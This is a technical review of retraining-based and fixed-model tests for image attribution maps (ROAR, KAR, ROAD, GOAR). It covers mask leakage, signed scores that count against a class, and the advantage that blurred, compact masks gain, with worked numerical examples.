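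Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best solution to the training problem when the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and each additional selected feature carries a penalty. Under these conditions, the optimal selector chooses at most one feature. They extend this result to uncertain labels. With many possible masks, each can stand for a different set of class probabilities, so the predictor does not need the pixel values.

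To expose the code, they scored the selected pixels with a separate network trained on randomly masked images, where the choice of pixels carried no information about the class. With the pixel chosen by L2X, this network's accuracy was 11.4%, about chance. For INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. The predictor in REAL-X, their own explainer, learns from random masks, so the selector cannot use the choice of pixels to signal the class to it. Accuracy for REAL-X fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

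The code can also leave out a feature that matters. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain who have a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging helps to predict survival, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can omit troponin from the explanation because its choice between the two kinds of image already reveals the test result to the predictor. In three simulated datasets where one feature likewise determined which others mattered, L2X selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases, and REAL-X selected it in every case.

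Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays, some showing an enlarged heart. L2X had the worst average rank, 3.57, and REAL-X had the best, 1.08. Yet the L2X predictor classified 75.0% of the test X-rays correctly, close to the 78.0% of a network that saw the full images.

ROAR's retraining doesn't guard against such codes. Jethani and colleagues point out that a network trained on the masked images can learn the code just as the original predictor did. KAR would be especially vulnerable, since it would train a new network on the same one-pixel images and could give L2X a nearly perfect score.

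### The fill and the explainer's reference

Changing the fill can introduce its own bias. Cai and colleagues object that most attribution methods explain a prediction relative to a reference input, and that a test with an unrelated fill measures something other than what those methods explain.

Suppose a model adds up the brightness of two pixels. Pixel A and its neighbours have brightness 0.9, while pixel B has brightness 0.3 and its neighbours 0.8. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.3. These scores are correct because turning each pixel black lowers the output by that amount. But filling A from its neighbours leaves the output unchanged, while filling B raises it by 0.5. A test with this fill would therefore rate a map higher if it ranked B first.

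The objection is sound, but it also applies to the earlier mean-colour fill, which does not match a black reference either. Using each method's own reference as the fill would bring back visible holes wherever the reference is a single colour. It would also test methods with different references on differently altered images. The mismatch probably matters more for ROAD, which measures how a fixed model responds to the change, than for retraining, which depends on the information left in the images.

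Cai and colleagues are also wary of generative fills, because a researcher no longer controls exactly what changes in the image. They are referring to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024), which subtracts the attribution map from the image instead of deleting pixels, so each pixel changes in proportion to its score. It then adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step, to turn the result back into a realistic image. A new network trains on these images. The measure is the number of images that the network has misclassified at the current strength of change or any weaker one, because an image changed strongly enough can become recognisable again.

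The diffusion step is meant to prevent leakage. When Park and colleagues left it out, every attribution method scored worse than a random map. Gradient maps of the retrained models showed grid-like patterns that were absent from the original model's maps. The subtracted maps had left traces in the images and the retrained models had learned to classify by them, so leakage can occur even when no region is cut out of an image.

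Park and colleagues argue that their method, GOAR, can distinguish maps that ROAR and ROAD cannot. In one experiment, the examples have 64 features, all with mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They added increasing amounts of noise to the correct map. GOAR's score fell as the noise grew, while ROAR's and ROAD's scores stayed the same. But all 64 features are equally informative here, so no order of deletion is better than another, and a test of rankings should find no difference. Park and colleagues partly accept this when they write that deleting pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank them.

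Their results on images cast more doubt on noisy linear imputation. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, all attribution methods did worse than random under both ROAR and a version of ROAD with retraining. One possible reason is that some leakage remains despite the fill. Another is that this deletion order leaves informative pixels with negative scores in place. GOAR separated the methods more clearly, but it needs the diffusion model as well as retraining. Altering all of CIFAR-10 took three to four minutes on one graphics card. Park and colleagues also warn that the diffusion model may fail to remove traces that vary slowly across the image.

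### ROAD as a check for leakage

Researchers now often add ROAD as a check when they propose a new attribution method. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) change the path along which integrated gradients collects its gradients, so that the broad structure of the image appears before the fine detail. They ran ROAD on ImageNet with three networks to rule out leakage through the mask. They subtracted the score with the most relevant pixels deleted first from the score with the least relevant deleted first. On ResNet-18, the difference was 0.267 for their method and 0.252 for the runner-up, which starts from a blurred image. Their method also led on the other two networks.

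It is unclear how much this check shows about leakage. Kim and colleagues describe the fill as a "fixed imputer" but also mention random noise in it, so they may or may not have used noisy linear imputation. And since the model in ROAD stays fixed, it cannot learn a code from the holes whichever fill they used. (ROAD also still tends to favour blurred maps.)

Leakage could matter only in their retraining experiment, which used ROAR with the mean colour. When half of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images were deleted using their method, a new network reached about 30% accuracy, the lowest of all the methods. Leakage raises accuracy, so it cannot have produced that low figure, but it may have raised the accuracies for the competing methods and so widened the gap.

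## Pixels that count against the class: why maps can score worse than random

On ImageNet, a network retrained without the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest is 4.7 points more accurate than one retrained after random deletion. Mask leakage may account for part of this gap, since random holes carry no information about the class. Cai and colleagues give another explanation, that attribution scores can be negative and ROAR deletes the pixels with the most negative scores last. This would apply even if a network could not detect the holes.

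### Which pixels survive

A pixel's score is positive if the pixel raised the model's output for the class and negative if it lowered that output. Suppose ten pixels have scores of 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −4. Deleting the 90% with the highest scores leaves only the pixel with −4, which had the second-largest effect on the output. Ranking by absolute score would delete that pixel second and leave one of the zeros. Random deletion would leave the −4 pixel in only one image out of ten.

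A pixel that counts against one class often counts for another. The downstroke of a handwritten 7, for example, may count against "7" because it looks like a 1. In the MNIST examples from Cai and colleagues, what remains of a 7 resembles a 1, and what remains of a 9 resembles a 4. The same procedure removes the downstroke from real 1s, because there it counts in favour of the class. A new network can then learn that a lone downstroke means 7.

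With only two classes, the exchange can be complete: cat images lose the pixels that count for "cat", dog images lose those that count for "dog", and the new network learns to treat leftover dog-like pixels as a sign of a cat. Cai and colleagues call this information swapping and note that *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) had already raised the concern for two classes.

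The preprint of that work, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), describes 21 metrics for explanations and leaves out retraining because it can produce "misleading results in certain situations". For the metrics that hide features, Lundberg and colleagues measure the change in the model's output when the ranking runs from the most positive score down. When the ranking uses absolute scores, they measure accuracy, because deleting features that push in both directions should not move the output in any particular direction. ROAR measures accuracy with a signed ranking, a combination that is not on their list.

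### A feature that becomes more informative

Cai and colleagues call a feature secondary evidence for class A if it carries information about A but more about another class, B. They state in Theorem 1 that ROAR's deletions make such a feature more informative about A than it was in the intact images.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a feature appears in every image of class B, in half the images of class A and nowhere else. This feature is in 15% of all images, and a third of those belong to A. If the feature scores positive in images of B and negative in images of A, deletion removes it from B and leaves it in A. The chance that an image with the feature belongs to A then rises from 1/3 to 1.

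We calculate the gain in bits from the entropies. Before we look at the feature, the entropy of whether an image belongs to A is 0.469 bits.

- In the intact data, 15% of images have the feature and an entropy of 0.918 bits. The other 85% belong to A with probability 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%, which gives 0.323 bits. The average is 0.412, so the feature carries 0.057 bits.
- After deletion, 5% of images have the feature and no uncertainty is left about them. The other 95% belong to A with probability 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, which gives 0.297 bits. The average is 0.283, so the feature carries 0.186 bits.

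The information about A more than triples. But the retrained network has to tell all ten classes apart, and the feature is now less useful for that because it no longer identifies B. The table gives both quantities in bits, assuming that a deleted feature looks the same as an absent one.

| Treatment of the feature | Information about A or not A | Information about all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
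| Left intact | 0.057 | 0.510 |
| Deleted where its score is positive | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Deleted at random from 90% of images | 0.004 | 0.037 |
| Deleted from every image | 0 | 0 |

The comparison between the second and third rows, not the theorem's comparison between the first two, therefore explains why a map can do worse than chance. At 90% deletion, deleting by signed score leaves five times as much information in this feature as deleting at random. Ranking by absolute score could produce the last row, provided the feature has a strong effect in both classes.

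The sign problem overlaps with mask leakage. Whether the feature is kept or removed depends on the class that the explained model predicted from the rest of the image, so the feature's presence now carries some of that information too. If the new network can also recognise the holes, a hole at this position identifies B, and the position carries 0.648 bits about the ten classes, more than it does in the intact images. An invisible fill removes the information carried by the hole, but not the information added to the feature's presence.

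### The assumption in the proof

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the feature is more common than the class, as in the example (15% against 10%). The theorem does not need this assumption, and the step that uses it is wrong.

Let γ be the share of images in class A, p the share that have the feature, and α the probability of A given the feature. Deletion removes the feature from a share δ = (1 − α)p of all images. With h(α) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability α, and r(x) for x log₂ x, the gain in information about A is

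gain = p h(α) − R, where

R = [r(1 − p + δ) − r(1 − p)] − [r(1 − γ) − r(1 − γ − δ)].

R cannot be negative, because both brackets measure the change in r over a step of the same length, the first step never starts at a lower x than the second, and the slope of r increases with x. Cai and colleagues argue that R is negative whenever p is greater than γ, so that both terms add to the gain, but they use a first-order approximation that replaces each bracket with a slope times δ. In the example, this approximation gives R as −0.008 bits, while the exact value is +0.008. The gain is still positive because p h(α) is much larger, at 0.138 bits.

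A different condition guarantees a gain: the feature is at least as common in class A as in the other classes taken together. For a given frequency in A, the feature carries no information about A when it is equally common elsewhere, and carries more as its frequency elsewhere falls to zero. In the example, its frequency is 50% in A and 11% elsewhere.

Two variations show that the original assumption is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the first, the feature appears in 40% of B and 20% of A. It is in only 6% of all images, fewer than belong to A, but deletion raises its information about A from 0.019 to 0.069 bits. In the second, there are three equal classes, and the feature appears in every image of B and 10% of A. It is more common than A (37% against 33%), but deletion lowers its information about A from 0.125 to 0.055 bits. The feature's absence had helped to identify A in the intact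 images, and deletion removes that clue.

### Negative scores for pixels that support the class

Theorem 1 assumes the signs of the scores. But in the ten-class example, seeing the feature raises the probability of A from 10% to 33%, so it is not obvious why a correct map should give the feature a negative score in images of A.

The sign of the feature's score depends on the rest of the image. Suppose the other pixels alone make A 60% likely, B 30% and the remaining eight classes 10% together, and that the feature is independent of the other pixels within each class. With the feature present, the eight classes are impossible, and A has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3) = 50%. With the feature absent, B is impossible, and A has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1) = 75%. The feature therefore counts against A. If B were 10% likely and the eight classes 30% together,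 A would have a probability of 75% with the feature and 50% without it, so the same feature would count for A. The feature gets a negative score only where the other pixels make B more likely than the eight classes combined.

Theorem 2 describes the same effect inside a network. A classifier computes one output per class, which can be any real number. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each output and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities that add up to one. A pixel that raises the output for class A can therefore lower the probability of A if it raises the output for a strong rival class more.

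| Class | Output without the pixel | Probability | Output with the pixel | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 66.5% | 2.5 | 48.0% |
| B | 1.0 | 24.5% | 2.5 | 48.0% |
| C | 0.0 | 9.0% | 0.0 | 3.9% |

Here the pixel adds 0.5 to the output for A and 1.5 to the output for B. Cai and colleagues call it a weak positive contributor to A. In general, if a pixel adds ξ to the output for A and ξₖ to the output for each other class k, it lowers the probability of A exactly when

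e^ξ < the average of e^(ξₖ) over the other classes,

where each class counts in proportion to its probability without the pixel. In the table, the left side is 1.65 and the right side is 3.55. If B started at −2 and C at 1, the same pixel would raise the probability of A from 72% to 79%, because the class that it helps most would hardly matter.

So negative scores on the object itself don't prove that a map is wrong. The theorem applies to maps of the softmax probability, whereas a map of the output before softmax would give this pixel a positive score. Hooker and colleagues computed their maps for an "output activation", which could mean the output before or after softmax. The theorem also doesn't establish how common such pixels are in real photographs.

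For raw gradients, a negative score means only that the class output would rise if the pixel were darker. Suppose a pixel in a dark whisker has brightness 0.1 and a gradient of −2 for "cat". If the gradient stays constant, replacing the pixel with a mean grey of 0.5 lowers the output by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The pixel therefore supports "cat", even though its score of −2 places it near the bottom of the ranking.

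Integrated gradients corrects this only if its reference matches the fill. The whisker's score is (0.1 − 0.5) × (−2) = +0.8 with the grey fill as the reference, but 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 with a black reference. Hooker and colleagues used a black reference but replaced removed pixels with the mean colour, so some of their negative scores probably belonged to dark pixels that supported the class.

*A matter of attitude* (2023) deals with this by separating the pixels that should be brighter from those that should be darker. Overwriting the first group with black, or the second with white, weakened the original predictions more than using the standard gradient map did.

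### Accuracy with nine tenths of the pixels gone

Cai and colleagues repeated ROAR and KAR on three ten-class datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and STL-10, which has larger photographs. They trained a different network on each, with accuracies of 99.04%, 94.43% and 80.91% on intact images. The table shows accuracy after retraining on a tenth of the pixels, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
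|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST, KAR (higher is better) | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, KAR | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL-10, KAR | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

Under ROAR, all three methods score worse than random, as they did in the original experiments. Only the result for integrated gradients on STL-10 is unclear, because it is half a point above a random baseline whose runs have a standard deviation of 0.83. Under KAR, all three score better than random, although the gradient's lead on STL-10 is too small to be meaningful.

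This pattern fits the sign explanation. The highest and lowest tenths of a signed map both contain pixels with large effects, while the pixels in between have scores near zero. Either tenth should therefore contribute more to a new network's accuracy than a random tenth, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 both contribute at least nine points more.

Cai and colleagues suggest reading the two tests together. If a method assigns the signs correctly, the highest tenth should give a higher accuracy than the lowest. Integrated gradients passes on all three datasets, by 2 to 11 points. The gradient and SmoothGrad pass on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 their lowest tenth gives slightly higher accuracy. That is less surprising for these two methods, since the sign of a gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the class score, not whether the pixel supports the class.

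The 97.02% on MNIST may also arise because Cai and colleagues use the same value as the reference for integrated gradients and as the fill for deleted pixels. If that value is black, every black background pixel has a score of exactly zero, and deleting it changes nothing. Suppose a digit covers 150 of the 784 pixels and half of these have negative scores. ROAR leaves the 78 lowest-scoring pixels, which would include all 75 negative ones, while random deletion would leave about 15 pixels of the digit. The new network would be trained on five times as many digit pixels, which alone could account for much of its advantage.

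### What happens when the sign is dropped

If negative scores cause the problem, ranking pixels by absolute score should solve it. Hooker and colleagues tested this in their original paper by squaring every score, which gives the same ranking. They concluded that a score's magnitude may indicate far more about importance than its sign, and that a negative signal may matter as much as a positive one.

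Even so, squaring made the three basic methods only slightly better than random. The largest benefit that Hooker and colleagues describe was for guided backpropagation, where accuracy at 90% deletion fell by 8.4 points. They do not name the dataset. Subtracting that from the ImageNet result would give about 62%, compared with 63.5% for random deletion. The same drop would put accuracy about a point below random deletion on Food 101 but 13 points above it on Birdsnap, and the Birdsnap result would not match their description.

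The sign of the attributions can therefore explain why these maps scored worse than random, but not why they are hardly better than random without it. It also can't explain most of SmoothGrad-Squared's success, because on ImageNet about fifty points of its improvement over the plain gradient come from averaging over noisy copies of the image.

The edge detector's results are also hard to reconcile with the sign explanation. Its scores do not depend on any class, but at 90% deletion it did worse than random on all three original datasets, by 2.4 points on ImageNet and 6.2 on Birdsnap. A ranking can evidently fall below the random baseline without any negative scores. One possible reason is that deleting edges first leaves connected areas of even colour, which may be easier to learn from than scattered pixels.

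Cai and colleagues' tables include results for deleting pixels by absolute score only for a variant that retrains just the network's last layer. In that variant, none of the three methods did better than random deletion on CIFAR-10.

### The dispute over KAR

Hooker and colleagues had dismissed KAR because it separates the methods much less than ROAR does, but Cai and colleagues prefer it because it deletes the negative pixels early.

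Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce no negative scores, so ROAR ranks their pixels by magnitude alone, but it ranks the other methods' pixels by both sign and magnitude. Cai and colleagues attribute much of the wide spread in results under ROAR to this difference.

One can check the reply against the original results by looking at each group separately. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst methods in each group when a tenth of the pixels remain. The signed group contains the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The unsigned group contains SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, each applied to those three methods.

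| Dataset | Signed, KAR | Signed, ROAR | Unsigned, KAR | Unsigned, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.4 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 19.0 |
| Food 101 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| Birdsnap | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 11.2 |

KAR separates the results of the signed methods about as well as ROAR does, which supports Cai and colleagues. But ROAR still separates the unsigned methods more, even though the sign problem cannot arise for them, so the reply explains only part of the difference. KAR's figure of 14.2 on ImageNet depends on the suspect VarGrad result of 53.38%, and falls to 5.5 without it. In the newer experiments, KAR spreads the three methods more widely than ROAR on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but less widely on MNIST.

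Leakage can also drive accuracies apart, so a wide spread is not necessarily a good sign. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) likewise deletes the least relevant features first, on the grounds that a good map should rank redundant copies of the evidence highly and so maintain performance for as long as possible. But it also cites earlier work by the same group, which found that every attribution method analysed encoded some class information in its maps in more complex ways than outlining the object. Such leakage would raise a method's score under KAR.

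### Integrated gradients as the yardstick

Cai and colleagues judge the tests partly by whether they produce the expected ranking. They expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad because it models the absence of a feature explicitly, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient because it reduces noise. KAR produces this order on all three datasets and ROAR on none, which they take as evidence for KAR. (On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients leads SmoothGrad by only 0.41 points, less than the variation between runs.)

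This reasoning is close to circular, because a test required to rank integrated gradients first cannot show that the method is wrong. ROAR became well known because its results contradicted such expectations.

The theory behind the expectation is also open to doubt. On ImageNet, in the variant that retrains only the last layer, integrated gradients was hardly better than random for a Swin transformer, a network that processes an image in patches. This time Cai and colleagues attribute the poor result to the method rather than the test. They suggest two possible causes, one of which is cancellation. For the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², explained at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the reference, the two inputs are equal all along the straight path, so the gradients are zero and both inputs score zero. Yet resetting either input alone would change the output from 0 to 1. The explanation is plausible,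 but if a good result for integrated gradients is taken to confirm the test and a bad one to show a fault in the method, no result for integrated gradients can count against the test.

The shared reference value may also favour integrated gradients under KAR. When the background and fill are both black, the top tenth of an integrated gradients map consists almost entirely of digit pixels, while the top tenth of a gradient map may include background pixels that look the same whether kept or deleted. A map of random numbers multiplied by each pixel's difference from black would have the same advantage, despite containing no information about the model. Using such a map as a second baseline would show how much of integrated gradients' lead comes from the multiplication.

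Artificial data offer a more independent check. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024) built image datasets for one linear and three non-linear classification problems to measure how often attribution methods highlight features they should not. A researcher could run ROAR and KAR on such data to see which gives the more accurate maps a better score, although a map could again be penalized for correctly showing that a network uses a suppressor variable.

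## Blurred maps score better without saying more about the model

Negative scores cannot explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others scattered their deletions over the image. They left the reason to future research. Song, Cha and Seo argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for an ICML 2026 workshop) that ROAR favours compact masks whether or not the map describes the model well. Their main evidence is that blurring a map usually improves its score.

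### Why blurring cannot add information

Suppose a researcher blurs an attribution map without consulting the image or the network again. The blurred map then depends on the network only through the original map. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that such a step cannot add information. Let X be the image, E the explained model together with the attribution method, A the map and Ã the blurred map. Then

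I(E; A | X) ≥ I(E; Ã | X).

The proof counts the information that both maps together hold about E, once starting with the original map and once with the blurred one:

I(E; A, Ã | X) = I(E; A | X) + I(E; Ã | A, X)

I(E; A, Ã | X) = I(E; Ã | X) + I(E; A | Ã, X)

The last term of the first line is zero because A determines Ã. The last term of the second line cannot be negative, so I(E; A | X) is at least as large as I(E; Ã | X).

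For example, if four equally likely networks produce four different maps of the same picture, each map carries 2 bits of information about which network produced it. If blurring makes two of the maps identical, an average of 1.5 bits remains. Blurring cannot raise the amount above 2 bits.

Song and colleagues conclude that when a blurred map gets a better ROAR score, the improvement cannot come from additional information about the model.

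### A counterexample with two pixels

In their revised paper, Song and colleagues give a two-pixel counterexample in which the processed map contains no information about the model and still scores better. One can build a similar case from two networks and a filter.

Every picture has a left and a right pixel and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The left pixel always matches the class, and the right pixel matches it in 80% of the pictures. Network L uses only the left pixel, and network R uses only the right one. A correct map is therefore (1, 0) for L and (0, 1) for R.

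A maximum filter replaces each score with the highest score in its neighbourhood. Each map has only two pixels, so the filter turns both maps into (1, 1). Suppose the program breaks ties by deleting the left pixel first.

| Explained model | Map | Deleted pixel | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Correct, (1, 0) | Left | 80% |
| L | Filtered, (1, 1) | Left | 80% |
| R | Correct, (0, 1) | Right | 100% |
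| R | Filtered, (1, 1) | Left | 80% |

The correct maps contain 1 bit of information about which network they describe, while the filtered maps contain none. Yet under ROAR the filtered maps score as well as the correct ones for L and better for R. Fixed-model evaluation would instead favor the correct map for R, because R's accuracy falls to 50% without the right pixel but stays at 80% without the left one.

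The filtered map scores better because the left pixel is more informative in the data. If ties went to the right pixel instead, accuracy after removal would be 100% for both filtered maps, and filtering would make the score worse for L. The example proves that a ROAR score can improve while all information about the model disappears, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real maps.

### What the inequality leaves open

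The inequality applies to the scores in the map, but ROAR uses only the mask left after thresholding. The 2023 version of the paper claimed that blurring also cannot increase the information the altered images carry about the explainer. This does not follow, and the revised version acknowledges that the inequality does not determine whether the original or the processed mask carries more information.

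Suppose one network gives five pixels in a row scores of 5, 0, 3, 4, 3, and another gives them 5, 4, 3, 0, 0. Deleting the highest-scoring pixel removes the first pixel in both cases, so the mask does not distinguish the networks. If we first blur each map by adding the scores of a pixel's direct neighbours to its own, the highest-scoring pixel is the fourth for one network and the second for the other. The mask now carries one bit of information about which network produced the scores, although blurring added no information to the map.

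How correctly a map ranks pixels is also different from how much information it contains. Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the ranking but loses no information, because it can be undone. If a programming error had given the scores the wrong sign, this step would improve the explanation, and ROAR should rate it higher. Even a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel can be undone in exact arithmetic.

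A better score after processing therefore doesn't prove that the test is at fault. Masks that have no connection with any model provide stronger evidence against ROAR.

### Scattered pixels and one rectangle

Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random deletion on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One removes individual pixels, as the usual random baseline does, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after retraining.

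| Random deletion | 10% deleted | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

At 90% deletion, removing a rectangle lowers accuracy by 57 points more than removing scattered pixels. Removing a rectangle that covers 30% of the image lowers accuracy more than removing 90% of the pixels in a scattered pattern. An attribution method that drew random rectangles would therefore score much better than the usual baseline.

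The difference arises because neighbouring pixels are similar. In a 224-by-224 image, deleting 90% of the pixels at scattered positions leaves at least one pixel in about 93% of 5-by-5 windows, enough for a rough impression of the whole bird. If a square hole covers the same area, its centre is about 106 pixels from the nearest remaining pixel, and only narrow strips along the edges are left.

### Blurring real maps

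In their main experiment, Song and colleagues tested nine maps on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels and averaged the results of five trials. The maps include squared versions of the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, as well as SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Squared scores can't be negative, so the problem of pixels that count against the class doesn't arise for these maps.

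They processed each map with one of two small filters. The first was max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest score in a 3-by-3-pixel window around it. The second was a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, which replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it.

Even such a small window can change a mask substantially. Deleting 10% of a CIFAR-10 image removes 102 pixels. If the highest scores belong to isolated pixels, max-pooling spreads each one over nine positions, so about 11 peaks fill the mask. The mask then covers those peaks and their surroundings instead of the next 91 pixels in the original ranking.

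Max-pooling lowered mean accuracy in 74 of the 81 comparisons, and Gaussian blur lowered it in 76. Scores improved most on CUB-200. Under ROAD, which replaces the constant colour with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, the counts were 76 and 78.

These counts show only the direction of each change, and the comparisons are not independent because the same maps supply the masks for all three removal fractions. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation, since only about 40 of the 81 comparisons would show a decrease if there were no real effect.

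The result under ROAD also makes mask leakage unlikely to be the main cause, because ROAD's fill hides the mask better. Park and colleagues cite the paper among those that found problems with fixed replacement values, but blurred maps' advantage does not depend on a fixed value. ROAD's fill may even increase that advantage, because it can restore the colour of an isolated hole fairly well but not the middle of a large one.

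Song and colleagues extend their criticism to all tests that judge an explanation by altering the input. They tested only ROAR and ROAD, so the wider claim remains a conjecture. The shape effect could be much larger or smaller for a model that has never trained on images with holes.

### Total variation

To measure how compact the masks are, Song and colleagues use total variation, a quantity that image-restoration software uses to detect noise. In its simplest form, it adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring values:

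TV(m) = Σ |m(i, j) − m(i+1, j)| + Σ |m(i, j) − m(i, j+1)|.

For a mask with 1 at deleted positions and 0 elsewhere, total variation is the length of the border between deleted and intact pixels. Four separate deleted pixels inside an image have a total variation of 16, but a 2-by-2 block of them has a total variation of 8. In a 224-by-224 image with half of the pixels deleted, total variation is about 50,000 if the deleted pixels are scattered and about 630 if they form a single square.

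Song and colleagues then compared the unprocessed maps with one another. For each dataset and removal fraction, they fitted a straight line predicting retrained accuracy from total variation. In the 2023 version of the paper, these lines accounted for 83% to 96% of the variation in accuracy (R² of 0.83 to 0.96). The more compact a method's masks were, the lower the accuracy and the better the ROAR rating.

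This correlation alone can't separate the effect of a mask's shape from the effect of the explanation's quality. Each line is based on a handful of methods, and a method that correctly finds the object will also tend to produce a compact mask. The filtering experiment helps because it changes the mask's shape but keeps the network and attribution method the same. In that experiment, total variation and accuracy fell together for most methods.

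Grad-CAM was the exception, as neither filter consistently changed its scores. Its maps are already smooth, so a filter a few pixels wide hardly alters them. This fits the explanation based on mask shape, since the score should change little if the mask barely changes.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues had suspected earlier that smoothness helps Grad-CAM in ROAR. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), they computed gradients after removing the neurons that contributed least to a prediction. On CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, the fine-grained maps did not beat Grad-CAM, but a version computed at a hidden layer and enlarged to image size did. They suggested that grainy masks leave parts of each feature visible to the retrained network, but did not test this by smoothing the fine-grained maps.

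Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. Their method adds as much noise to the input as it can while preserving the prediction, and scores each pixel by the information that still gets through. It did slightly worse under ROAR than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which searches for a smooth mask. With its maps smoothed, it did about as well as both.

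ROAR deletes the same number of pixels for every method, so a smooth map can change only how the deleted pixels are arranged. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' explanation that smooth maps have an advantage because they cover more area.

### VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared reconsidered

These results suggest how the two best methods in the original ROAR experiments could have benefited from the shape of their masks. Suppose four neighbouring pixels on an object have gradients of magnitude 3, 0, 3 and 0 in one noisy copy of the image and 0, 3, 0 and 3 in another. Squaring the first copy's gradients gives 9, 0, 9 and 0, so the mask has gaps. Averaging the squares over both copies gives 4.5 for every pixel, so the mask removes all four or none. This could explain why squaring had little effect until Hooker and colleagues combined it with averaging.

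*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) supports this with theory, showing that taking a gradient amplifies fine detail, while averaging over altered inputs suppresses it.

One can roughly estimate how much shape contributes by comparing the rectangles on CUB-200 with VarGrad over guided backpropagation on Birdsnap, the bird dataset that Hooker and colleagues used. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy after each kind of compact deletion as a percentage of its accuracy after scattered random deletion on the same dataset.

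| Dataset and deletion | 10% deleted | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, random rectangle | 87% | 60% | 40% | 25% | 9% |
| Birdsnap, VarGrad | 64% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% |

At 10% deletion, VarGrad lowers accuracy far more than a random rectangle, which will often miss the bird. Shape alone might account for about a third of VarGrad's advantage over scattered deletion (13 of 36 points). That estimated share rises to almost nine tenths at 50% deletion, and at 90% the rectangle lowers accuracy more than VarGrad does. The results at small removal fractions are therefore better evidence that VarGrad finds something specific in the image.

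The comparison is limited because the datasets contain different photographs and different numbers of species. A solid rectangle is also more compact than most VarGrad masks, so it may overstate how much their shape contributes. Even a mask that reliably covers the bird need not depend on the explained model, since a bird detector could produce the same mask.

### When blurring removes noise

Blurring may also improve a map. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Saliency Strikes Back* that much of the fine detail in gradient maps is an artefact of the network's architecture. They removed this detail from the gradients and evaluated the resulting maps on a fixed ResNet-50. They scored the maps by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

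| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The filter raises SmoothGrad's score to VarGrad's level and closes more than half of the gap for the plain gradient. It does not help SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, perhaps because averaging squares or taking variances already smooths their maps.

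These scores don't show whether the filter removes noise or only gives the masks a shape that scores better. Muzellec and colleagues chose the filter's strength to maximise the same score, although on different images. They also found that another measure, which compares attribution scores with the effect of hiding random sets of pixels, gives higher scores to random maps with more fine detail, so a map's texture can evidently raise or lower its score, depending on the metric.

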